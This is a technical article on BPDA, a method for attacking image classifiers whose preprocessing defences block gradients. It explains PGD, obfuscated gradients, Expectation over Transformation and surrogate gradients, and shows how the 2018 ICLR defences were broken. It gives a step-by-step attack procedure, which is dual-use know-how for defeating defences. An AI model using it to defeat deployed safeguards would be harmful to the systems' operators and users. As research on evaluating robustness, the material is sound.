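# Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation: attacking image defences that cannot be differentiated

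## Adversarial examples and defences that block the gradient

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is a method of attacking image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to break defences that process a picture before classifying it and leave the attacker without a usable derivative, which ordinary attacks rely on.

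The attacker wants an adversarial example, which is an image x′ so close to a correctly classified image x that a person sees no difference, but that the classifier labels wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and made an adversarial example from every sample they tried. In their tests on handwritten digits, with black as 0 and white as 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Networks can therefore tolerate large random changes but are sensitive to small changes in certain directions, which the attacker has to find.

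### Measuring the change

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes on which much of this research runs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, each a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on the measure of distance:

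ℓ∞ distance = the largest of the differences |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

ℓ2 distance = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031, or about 8/255. A red value of 120 can then end up anywhere between about 112 and 128, and every red, green and blue value in the image can change by the same amount at once. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes. With the common setting of ℓ2 = 0.5, the attacker can move one value by half the full range, or all 3,072 values by roughly 0.009 each. However, papers scale the ℓ2 distance differently. Athalye and colleagues report it as a root-mean-square figure normalised by the number of pixels, so their ℓ2 budgets of about 0.005 are not directly comparable with 0.5.

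*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why changes of 3% per value can matter, using a single linear unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For ε = 0.031 and n = 3,072, that is about 95m. Random noise changes the sum far less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. In the paper's best-known example, a network that had recognised a panda labelled it a gibbon after a change of about one brightness level per value.

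### How an attacker finds the change

A classifier's loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how far the output of a model with weights θ is from the correct label y for an image x. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss on a fixed set of images. An attacker instead changes x to increase the loss, leaving θ fixed.

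The guide for doing so is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. It has one entry for each of the 3,072 numbers, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose a little. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one backward sweep. A network is a chain of layers, h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁) and so on, and by the chain rule of calculus the derivative of the whole chain is the product of the derivatives of its links. For three layers:

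∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂h₃ · ∂h₃/∂h₂ · ∂h₂/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂x

In a real network these factors are vectors and matrices, but the principle is the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. The stronger and now standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

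xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π returns the image to the permitted budget, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each value to within ε of its original. With steps of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a value that starts at 120 and whose gradient stays positive moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there. The settings have changed little since. The framework for automated robustness testing described in *Auto-ART* (2026) defaults to ε = 0.031, a step of 0.007 and 100 iterations.

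Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. As evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The conjecture holds only if the gradient carries information, which a defender can easily prevent.

Suppose that one pixel value passes through three layers whose slopes are 2, 3 and 0.5. The product is 3, so raising the pixel by 0.031 raises the loss by about 0.093. If a defence first rounds the value to the nearest tenth, a pixel at 0.42 becomes 0.4, and a slight change to the pixel doesn't alter that result. The slope of the rounding step is therefore 0, and the product becomes 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0 = 0. In the PGD formula the sign of zero is zero, so xₜ₊₁ equals xₜ and the attack stays where it started. The model is still vulnerable, because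 raising the pixel from 0.42 to 0.451 changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, which raises the loss by about 0.3, three times as much as without the defence.

### What the attacker knows

Whether a defence holds depends on what one assumes about the attacker. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence, but not the random numbers that a randomised defence draws at test time. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can only observe the model's outputs. Such an attacker can still make adversarial examples on another model and try them on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks work surprisingly often against undefended networks, but they can be much weaker than direct attacks. Mądry and colleagues tested a hardened CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD. Its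 accuracy was 50.0% when they ran the attack on the network itself and 86.0% when they transferred adversarial examples from an unhardened copy.

"Gray-box" has no settled meaning. Some authors use it for an attacker who has the classifier's weights but does not know about the defence, others for one who knows the defence but not all of its parameters. Athalye and colleagues avoided redefining the term again by listing what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, the test-time randomness, and access to the model's answers. Accuracy under a gray-box attack is hard to interpret without such a list. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) finds no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. It asks for adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence.

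### Defences that transform the image first

Many defences place a preprocessor g, such as JPEG compression, in front of an existing classifier f, so that the defended model computes f(g(x)) for a picture x. Since f still has to recognise the picture, designers choose g so that its output resembles its input, g(x) ≈ x, and hope that it removes the attacker's small changes. If g is smooth, the attacker can differentiate through g and f together, which is often enough to defeat the defence. Most of the defences that looked strong in 2018 used a g for which this attack fails.

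Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design makes the gradients useless to an attacker, although adversarial examples still exist. This is a special case of gradient masking, an older term that also covers models whose training leaves them with misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing, zero or wrong because some step is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. For example, reducing an image's bit depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, which gives the staircase function in the example above. To get around shattered gradients, an attacker can use BPDA, which runs the real step in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

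Stochastic gradients arise when a defence is randomised. A defence by Xie and colleagues (2018) resized each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 and padded it at random to 331 by 331, so a gradient computed for one draw was of little use for the next. Its designers attacked it with a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and considered a wider attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over fresh random draws, and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031.

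Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output, because the chain rule multiplies many factors together. The product of a thousand factors is below 10⁻⁴⁵ if each is 0.9 and above 10⁴¹ if each is 1.1, and neither value is useful for choosing a step. PixelDefend, which rebuilds the image with a generative network before classification, is one such defence. Its designers dismissed an attack through the whole system partly for this reason.

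Seven of nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations relied on obfuscated gradients. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

### When an attack finds nothing

How could so many evaluations go wrong in the same way? Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the difficulty into two formulas. The quantity of interest is the adversarial risk, the average over test images of the worst loss within the budget:

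true risk = average of [ max L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

measured risk = average of L(θ, x̂, y), where x̂ is the image that the attack returned

Since x̂ is only one of the permitted images, the measured risk can never exceed the true risk. For the same reason, measured robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, can never be lower than its true value. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the two risks the model's obscurity to that attack. A defender can lower the measured risk by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for this attack to find, and readers can't tell which from the published number.

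They estimated the gap by attacking without gradients, measuring how the loss responded to small random changes in the image. A denoising defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% accuracy in its original evaluation to 0%. The attack could change each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255. PixelDefend fell from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10. Scores that don't rely on attacks can have the same problem. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) reports that a staircase function can mislead CLEVER, a score meant to estimate how large a change a network can withstand.

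Only a proof can rule out adversarial examples that attacks failed to find, and proofs are hard to obtain. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, includes one model with a proof that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot fall below 32.24% under perturbations of up to 8/255. The standard battery of attacks reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 0.40 percentage points. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

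### Adversarial training

The main defence that does not obfuscate its gradients is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues choose the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over all changes within the budget. In practice, they attack each batch of training images with PGD (seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale) and train on the results. Training on attacks that take a single large step fails at this budget, because the network overfits to the narrow range of images they produce and gains no robustness to PGD. On CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in this defence and measured 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, by far the highest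 among the CIFAR-10 defences they examined.

Later attacks have lowered that figure only slightly, to 44.04% on the RobustBench leaderboard, where an undefended network scores 0%. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool. The top-ranked model is an adversarially trained network from 2024 that learned from an additional 300 million synthetic images. It reaches 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it as number one. Most entries score far lower. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 98 defended models in this category, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%, and estimates that they lose an average of 7.59 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

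*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only models that in general have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and contain no optimisation loop, so that the comparison stays meaningful. These rules roughly correspond to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. The filter is imperfect. MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after training, seemed to raise the top-ranked model's score from 73.71% to 75.28%, the figure that Bunzel gives for the most robust model of all. An attack with BPDA has since reduced that score to 73.10%, below that of the same network without MeanSparse.

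## How the substitution on the backward pass works

BPDA replaces one factor in the chain rule, the derivative of the step that blocks the gradient, with the derivative of a smooth function called the surrogate.

### The identity as surrogate

Let L(z) be the loss of the undefended classifier f on an image z, with the weights and the correct label held fixed. A preprocessor g turns the attacker's image x into z = g(x), so the defended model has the loss L(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient is

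∇ₓ L(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇L(z) at z = g(x)

J(x) is the Jacobian of g, a table of the rates at which each output of g changes with each input. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. If g rounds the pixels, every entry is 0, except at the rounding boundaries, where the derivative doesn't exist. The other factor, ∇L(z), can be computed as usual because f is an ordinary network.

Athalye and colleagues rely on the fact that designers choose g so that g(x) ≈ x. They replace the derivative of g with that of the identity function, s(x) = x, which makes J(x) the identity matrix:

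∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇L(z) at z = g(x)

The attacker therefore preprocesses the image x, computes the gradient of f at the preprocessed image, and uses that gradient to change x. The gradient of f at x would be that of the undefended classifier and would ignore the defence's changes to the image. In the earlier example of three layers with slopes 2, 3 and 0.5, rounding added a factor of 0. The identity replaces that factor with 1, so the product is 3 again.

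g(x) ≈ x doesn't imply that the derivative of g is close to 1. A staircase can stay close to a straight ramp everywhere and still have a different slope at almost every point. The substitution therefore needs a separate justification, which comes after the example below.

### The general case

The troublesome step may also sit deeper in the network, or have an output that looks nothing like its input. Suppose that the second of three layers, f₂, has no useful derivative. The attacker chooses a differentiable function s with s(h₁) ≈ f₂(h₁) and computes

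∂L/∂x ≈ ∂L/∂h₃ · ∂h₃/∂h₂ · ∂s/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂x

Only the third factor differs from the exact product. All four factors, including the surrogate's derivative, use the values h₁, h₂ and h₃ that the real model produced on the forward pass. If several layers block the gradient, each gets its own surrogate.

Dhillon and Carlini (2020) point out in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the result of the substitution is neither the gradient of the defended model nor the gradient of the model with the surrogate built in. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* that a product of derivatives of this kind is generally not the gradient of any function.

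Programming it takes very little work. The toolbox that Ding, Wang and Jin (2019), in *advertorch v0.1*, describe has a wrapper for the defence, to which the attacker supplies either a surrogate function or its derivative. For the identity this takes one line. Another method, given in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), works in any software that computes derivatives automatically. It replaces each call to the troublesome function h with

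h†(x) = h(x) + s(x) − c(s(x))

where c returns its input unchanged but the software treats the result as a constant. The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, so the value is still h(x). In the backward pass only the middle term has a derivative, and the slope is that of s.

Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA also works on a differentiable network whose exact gradient is of little use. For example, the classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) run an optimisation on each image before classifying it, which obscures the gradient. When the attack replaced this optimisation with the identity on the backward pass, accuracy dropped significantly.

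### The attack step by step

Combined with PGD, the full procedure is as follows.

1. Find every step of the defended model that blocks the gradient and choose a surrogate for each.
2. Set x′ to the original image, or to a random point within the perturbation budget.
3. Run the real defended model on x′, store the values at every layer, and compute the loss.
4. If the real model's label is wrong, save x′ as an adversarial example.
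5. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels. At each blocked step, multiply by the surrogate's derivative at that step's real input.
6. Move x′ by α times the sign of the resulting gradient, and clip it to the budget. The move applies to the unprocessed image x′, not to g(x′).
7. Return to step 3 until the iterations run out.

### The straight-through estimator

When the surrogate is the identity, BPDA is the same as the straight-through estimator used to train neural networks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named the estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Yin and colleagues trace it to the perceptron of the 1950s, whose learning rule treats a hard threshold as if it were the identity.

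Bengio and his co-authors wanted to save computation by using neurons that output either 0 or 1 to switch off parts of a network. Such a neuron's derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so the estimator takes the gradient with respect to the neuron's output and uses it as the gradient with respect to its input. The paper calls this "clearly a biased estimator" and notes that it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but that this is not guaranteed when the gradient passes through more layers. Even so, in a test on handwritten digits it had the lowest test error of the seven methods compared, at 1.39%. The runner-up, at 1.60%, also switched off parts of the network, but with neurons that ordinary backpropagation can train. Multiplying the gradient by the derivative of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that resembles the threshold more closely, made the results worse.

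An attack uses the estimator in the same calculation as training, but changes the image's pixels instead of the network's weights.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.60 and 0.40. The defence rounds each to the nearest multiple of 0.25, and the classifier's score is the first rounded pixel minus the second. The label flips when the score exceeds 0.22.

Both pixels round to 0.50, giving a score of 0. A small change to either pixel doesn't change the score, so the true gradient is zero and ordinary PGD never moves. But the gradient of the score with respect to the rounded pixels is (1, −1), and the identity surrogate passes it through unchanged. The attacker therefore raises the first pixel and lowers the second, each by 0.02 per step.

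| | Pixels | After rounding | Real score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Step 1 | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Step 2 | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Nothing seems to happen at the first step. At the second step, the first pixel crosses the rounding boundary at 0.625 and the other pixel crosses the one at 0.375. The real score jumps to 0.50 and the label flips.

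An attacker who drops the rounding on both passes sees only the scores in the last column. After one step the score is 0.24, above the threshold, so the attacker stops and reports a success. But the real model still rounds the image to (0.50, 0.50) and gives it the original label.

Keeping the real defence on the forward pass prevents false reports of success. It also ensures that the gradient of f is computed at the image f actually receives, which matters because the gradient of a deep network changes from image to image. In the example the gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so an attacker who left out the rounding and kept going would have reached the right image by luck. An attacker who uses the surrogate on both passes is attacking a different model and hoping that the result transfers to the defended one. Athalye and colleagues tried this on two of the defences they broke. It was completely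 ineffective against PixelDefend, and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a string of zeros and ones.

The attacker must also keep the unrounded image between steps. Someone who saved the rounded pixels would go from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.52, 0.48), round back to (0.50, 0.50), and repeat this forever. Li, De and colleagues (2017), in *Training Quantized Nets*, describe the same problem in networks whose weights can take only a few values. If the updates are much smaller than the rounding step, the weights may never leave their starting values. A training method called BinaryConnect avoids this by adding up the updates in an unrounded copy:

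wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − α · ∇L(Q(wₜ))

Q is the rounding function. This is the BPDA update with the identity surrogate, except that it has a minus sign, because training lowers the loss, and it omits the sign function and clipping used in PGD.

### Why an inexact gradient can be enough

Rounding to the nearest 0.25 is flat almost everywhere, but its output rises by 0.25 each time the input rises by 0.25, so its average slope is 1. The identity surrogate has that slope at every point. It approximates how rounding behaves over distances of a step or more, whereas the true derivative only describes changes too small to matter to the attacker.

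A direction can be useful without being exact. For a smooth loss, a small step of size α in direction d changes the loss by about α·d·∇L, which is positive whenever d is less than 90 degrees from the gradient. On a staircase, the exact gradient is zero, so the same principle applies to the uphill trend across several stairs.

PGD is even less sensitive to errors in the surrogate, because it uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. If the preprocessor treats each pixel separately, as rounding does, any surrogate with a positive slope gives the same step as the identity. If the preprocessor mixes pixels, some signs will be wrong. Suppose all the entries of the ideal gradient have the same size and the surrogate gets 70% of the signs right. The step then gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times as much as a step with every sign right, so the attack needs about two and a half times as many steps to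 make the same progress.

That estimate assumes the errors vary from step to step and so average out. If the surrogate gets the same pixels wrong at every step, those pixels drift to the wrong edge of the budget and stay there however long the attack runs. Athalye and colleagues rely on the errors averaging out when they call the approximation good enough over many iterations, a claim they present as an empirical finding rather than a theorem.

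### What theory proves

The existing proofs concern training. Yin and colleagues studied a network with two layers, whose neurons output 0 or 1 and whose inputs are random draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Although the loss on each example is a step function of the first-layer weights w, its average over all possible inputs is smooth and has a proper gradient. They asked whether the averaged straight-through gradient points in roughly the same direction. With the slope of a ReLU as surrogate (1 for positive inputs, 0 for negative ones), the inner product of the two is

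sin θ · (v·v*)² / (2 (√(2π))³ ‖w‖) ≥ 0

Here θ is the angle between w and the weights that generated the labels, and v and v* are the current and true second-layer weights. The inner product is never negative, so the two directions are never more than 90 degrees apart. Yin and colleagues proved that training with small enough steps then keeps lowering the average loss and settles at a minimum or a saddle point, as long as w doesn't shrink towards zero. The same holds for a clipped ReLU, whose slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere.

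The identity works less well, even though its inner product is twice as large. Its averaged gradient does not vanish at certain local minima, so training can approach one and then move away again. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same weakness. In a 20-layer network with neuron outputs rounded to 4 bits, the identity reached 54.16% accuracy, the ReLU 86.59% and the clipped ReLU 91.24%. On a small network for handwritten digits, all three were within a percentage point of each other.

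This matters less for an attack on rounded pixels, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, where the clipped ReLU and the identity are the same function. The attack also usually replaces a single step at the input rather than one in every layer, so the errors don't compound.

Other proofs relax some of these assumptions but add new ones. *Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) drops the assumption of unlimited data. It shows that, for a two-layer network with binary weights and n-dimensional Gaussian inputs, on the order of n² examples are enough for the average of the iterates to converge to the right weights, and on the order of n⁴ for the iterates themselves to reach them. In the paper's experiments, the method failed on general non-Gaussian data, though normalising the data helped. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized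 Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) does not assume Gaussian inputs. It considers a wide enough two-layer network that starts from zero weights and is trained with a hinge loss and the identity on the backward pass. Training then follows exactly the path of subgradient descent on a different, convex loss. But such a network predicts like a linear classifier, which makes the problem far easier than attacking a deep network.

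The result of Li and colleagues is the closest in form to BPDA. They proved that, for a convex loss, BinaryConnect comes within a fixed distance of the lowest loss, proportional to the rounding step. For a quadratic loss, this distance is zero. This suggests that identity BPDA should work best against fine rounding. With coarse rounding, the distance can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. *ProxQuant* (2018), by Bai, Wang and Liberty, shows that when the weights can only be −1 or 1, BinaryConnect may fail to converge from any starting point.

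Hardly any of these assumptions hold for an attack. Yin and colleagues average the loss over infinitely many random inputs, which makes it smooth, but an attacker works with the loss on one image. The classifier has dozens of layers instead of two, and its loss is not a convex or concave function of the pixels. The attacker must also keep the change to the image small, and the limit may be narrower than a single rounding step. The proofs cover thresholds and rounding, which act on one number at a time, while JPEG compression or a generative network changes many pixels together.

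An attack is easier than training in one respect, because training has to end at a good set of weights, while an attack only has to reach one image that the real model gets wrong. Instability is harmless if such an image appears at any step, and the real forward pass confirms the error, so no theorem is needed to trust a success. If the attack fails, however, a defender cannot conclude from this theory that the image has no adversarial examples nearby.

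### Where surrogates come from

The identity is the simplest choice because it needs no preparation and the attacker never has to differentiate through the preprocessor. It works only when the preprocessor's output has the same shape and roughly the same content as its input, which rules it out for thermometer encoding. It can also discard useful information. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, discusses a defence that drops random pixels and then fills them in by a method called matrix estimation. The defence's designers had replaced the whole process with the identity. But dropping a pixel is a differentiable operation, so the study suggests approximating only the matrix estimation and using exact derivatives for the rest.

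A hand-made smooth function can follow the real step more closely. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* describes a trade-off between matching the step closely, which reduces the bias of the gradient, and keeping the gradient informative, so that it neither vanishes nor explodes. For example, a threshold that jumps from 0 to 1 can have the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) as its surrogate, where x is the distance from the threshold. With k = 10, the slope is 2.5 at the threshold and still about 2 at a distance of 0.1. With k = 100, the curve is a much better match, but the slope is 25 at the threshold and less than 0.005 at a distance of 0.1, so the attacker again has almost no gradient there.

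When the attacker can't find a formula that approximates the step, they can train a network to imitate it, using pairs of inputs and outputs from the real defence. Yin and colleagues mention an early case outside security, in which a trained layer supplied the derivative for a classifier that was awkward to differentiate. Attackers have used trained surrogates most against BaRT, a defence that applies random chains of transformations (see "Random chains of transformations (BaRT)"). This approach takes the most work, because the attacker has to collect the pairs, train the network, and backpropagate through it at every step of the attack. The network is also trained to match the defence's outputs, which doesn't ensure that the slopes match. For example, the functions x and x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, yet the slope of the second varies between −9 and 11.

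All three kinds of surrogate tend to need more iterations than an exact gradient, and the number depends on how often the surrogate's gradient points the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a defence that cleans images before classifying them, uses identity BPDA with 20 and with 200 steps, and explains that it runs so many because the gradient is approximate. A poor surrogate can also weaken an attack, and Dhillon and Carlini warn that attacks often perform worse with BPDA than without it unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

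### Adding Expectation over Transformation

Many preprocessors are random as well as non-differentiable, and EOT deals with the randomness. The method comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, who wanted to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. They treated the viewpoint as a random transformation t and optimised the average result. Against a randomised defence, t is the defence's own random transformation, and the attacker follows the gradient of the average loss:

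∇ₓ E[ L(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(tₖ(x))

The attacker draws K transformations t₁ to t_K at each step, computes a gradient for each and averages them.

The first equality swaps the gradient and the average, which is valid for smooth transformations but not for rounding. For example, a defence might add a random amount between −0.125 and 0.125 to a pixel and then round it to the nearest 0.25. A pixel at 0.60 becomes 0.50 in 60% of draws and 0.75 in 40%, so its average is 0.60. At 0.62 the shares are 52% and 48%, and the average is 0.62. The average therefore has a slope of 1, but almost every individual draw has a slope of 0. EOT alone fails against this defence because it averages the slopes of K draws, which gives zero however large K is.

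BPDA supplies the missing slope in each draw. With the identity as surrogate, the combined gradient is

(1/K) · Σₖ ∇L(zₖ), with zₖ = gₖ(x)

where gₖ is the preprocessor with its k-th set of random numbers. If the defender classifies by averaging the model's outputs over several draws, the attacker should compute the loss of that averaged output and not the average of the separate losses. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives the formula for this version and calls the combination the strongest attack then known against preprocessing defences.

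The number of draws greatly affects the result. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a randomised defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 percentage points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 accounted for 6.34 points of the drop, so even 20 draws may have been too few. Computation grows in proportion to the number of draws, and an attack of 200 steps with 20 draws each runs the defence 4,000 times per image. If the defender fixes the random seed and the attacker knows it, as in one of the tests in *PurSAMERE*, the defence is no longer random and BPDA alone is enough.

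### How the nine defences of 2018 fell

The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations accepted 13 papers on defences, according to Athalye and colleagues. The table shows what worked against each of the nine defences in their case study, and the accuracy each retained on its own. The first seven are those with obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and the ℓ2 budgets are normalised, as in the study.

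| Defence | Data and budget | Successful attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | BPDA with a hand-made surrogate | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | BPDA, EOT or both, depending on the transformation | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | BPDA, partly successful | 55% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
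| Stochastic Activation Pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | EOT (later corrected to BPDA) | 0% (corrected: 0.1%) |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | None beyond ordinary attacks | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | None beyond ordinary attacks | 15% |

The attacks broke PixelDefend almost completely, leaving it with 9% accuracy. They only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues fully broke an idealised version of Defense-GAN with a third technique, reparameterisation, which searches only among images that the preprocessor should leave unchanged. The actual program changes those images slightly, which made this attack fail, and BPDA succeeded only some of the time.

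Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's distances to its neighbours are distributed. Its designers proposed it for studying and detecting adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues needed neither BPDA nor EOT to evade detection. They attacked the undefended classifier until it assigned the wrong label with very high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of the resulting images as normal.

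The entry for Stochastic Activation Pruning needed a correction. This defence drops neurons at random, with those that have large values more likely to be kept, and averages the output over many runs. In 2020, Carlini and Dhillon, the defence's lead designer, found that the attackers' copy had left out the averaging. Without it, the copy had to drop fewer neurons than the original to restore accuracy on clean images, which weakened the defence. The EOT attack failed against a correct version. Even after 10,000 iterations, it could force a chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images, while adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network succeeded on 70%.

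That difference suggested that the undefended network had the better gradient. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the random dropping on the forward pass and removed it on the backward pass, which is BPDA with the original network's layers as surrogates. Accuracy fell to 0.1%. The count of six complete breaks and one partial break is unchanged, but five of the seven now use BPDA instead of four. Dhillon and Carlini found the mistake only because both teams had published their code.

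## Reducing the number of pixel levels

Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value in an image to one of a few evenly spaced levels. For k levels between 0 and 1, the preprocessor is

g(x) = round( (k − 1) · x ) / (k − 1)

A standard image stores each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. Keeping 3 bits leaves 8 levels, spaced 1/7 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A red value of 110 out of 255 (0.431) rounds to 3/7. If an attacker with a budget of 8 raises it to 118, it still rounds to 3/7, so the change disappears. But a value of 120, which also rounds to 3/7, rounds to 4/7 when the attacker raises it to 128.

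### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed this defence in *Feature Squeezing*. They argued that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more ways to construct adversarial examples. Their detector runs the classifier on the original image and on "squeezed" copies, some with pixel values rounded to fewer levels and some blurred, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Against attacks not designed to evade it, the detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while rejecting around 5% of ordinary images.

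They also tested rounding on its own, with 100 images per attack. On CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding lowered clean accuracy only from 94.84% to 93.11%. It raised accuracy from 0% to 84% against an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the classifier. It helped much less against attacks that raise the loss without looking for the smallest change. Accuracy rose from 15% to 21% against the single-step gradient attack and from 8% to 29% against an iterated version similar to PGD. This is probably because an image altered by the smallest change is only just misclassified. Rounding to 16 levels moves each value by up to 0.033, which can be enough to return such an image to its original class.

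Xu and colleagues did not recommend rounding as a defence by itself, and gave an example of how it can fail. With 1-bit rounding, an attacker can submit an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but after rounding, the classifier receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) nevertheless tested a 3-bit version on ImageNet as one of five stand-alone defences. They expected it to remove small adversarial variations, but found it weak against an attacker who had the weights of the network trained on rounded images, even if the attacker did not know about the rounding.

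### How much of the attack survives rounding

Rounding to 8 levels has seven thresholds, each halfway between neighbouring levels, and its derivative is zero everywhere else. How far an attacker can change the rounded image does not depend on this derivative and can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Suppose that pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the attacker wants to raise them with a budget of ε = 0.031. Only values less than 0.031 below a threshold can cross it:

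share that can cross = 7 × 0.031 ≈ 0.22

jump for each = 1/7 ≈ 0.143

average shift = 0.22 × 0.143 ≈ 0.031

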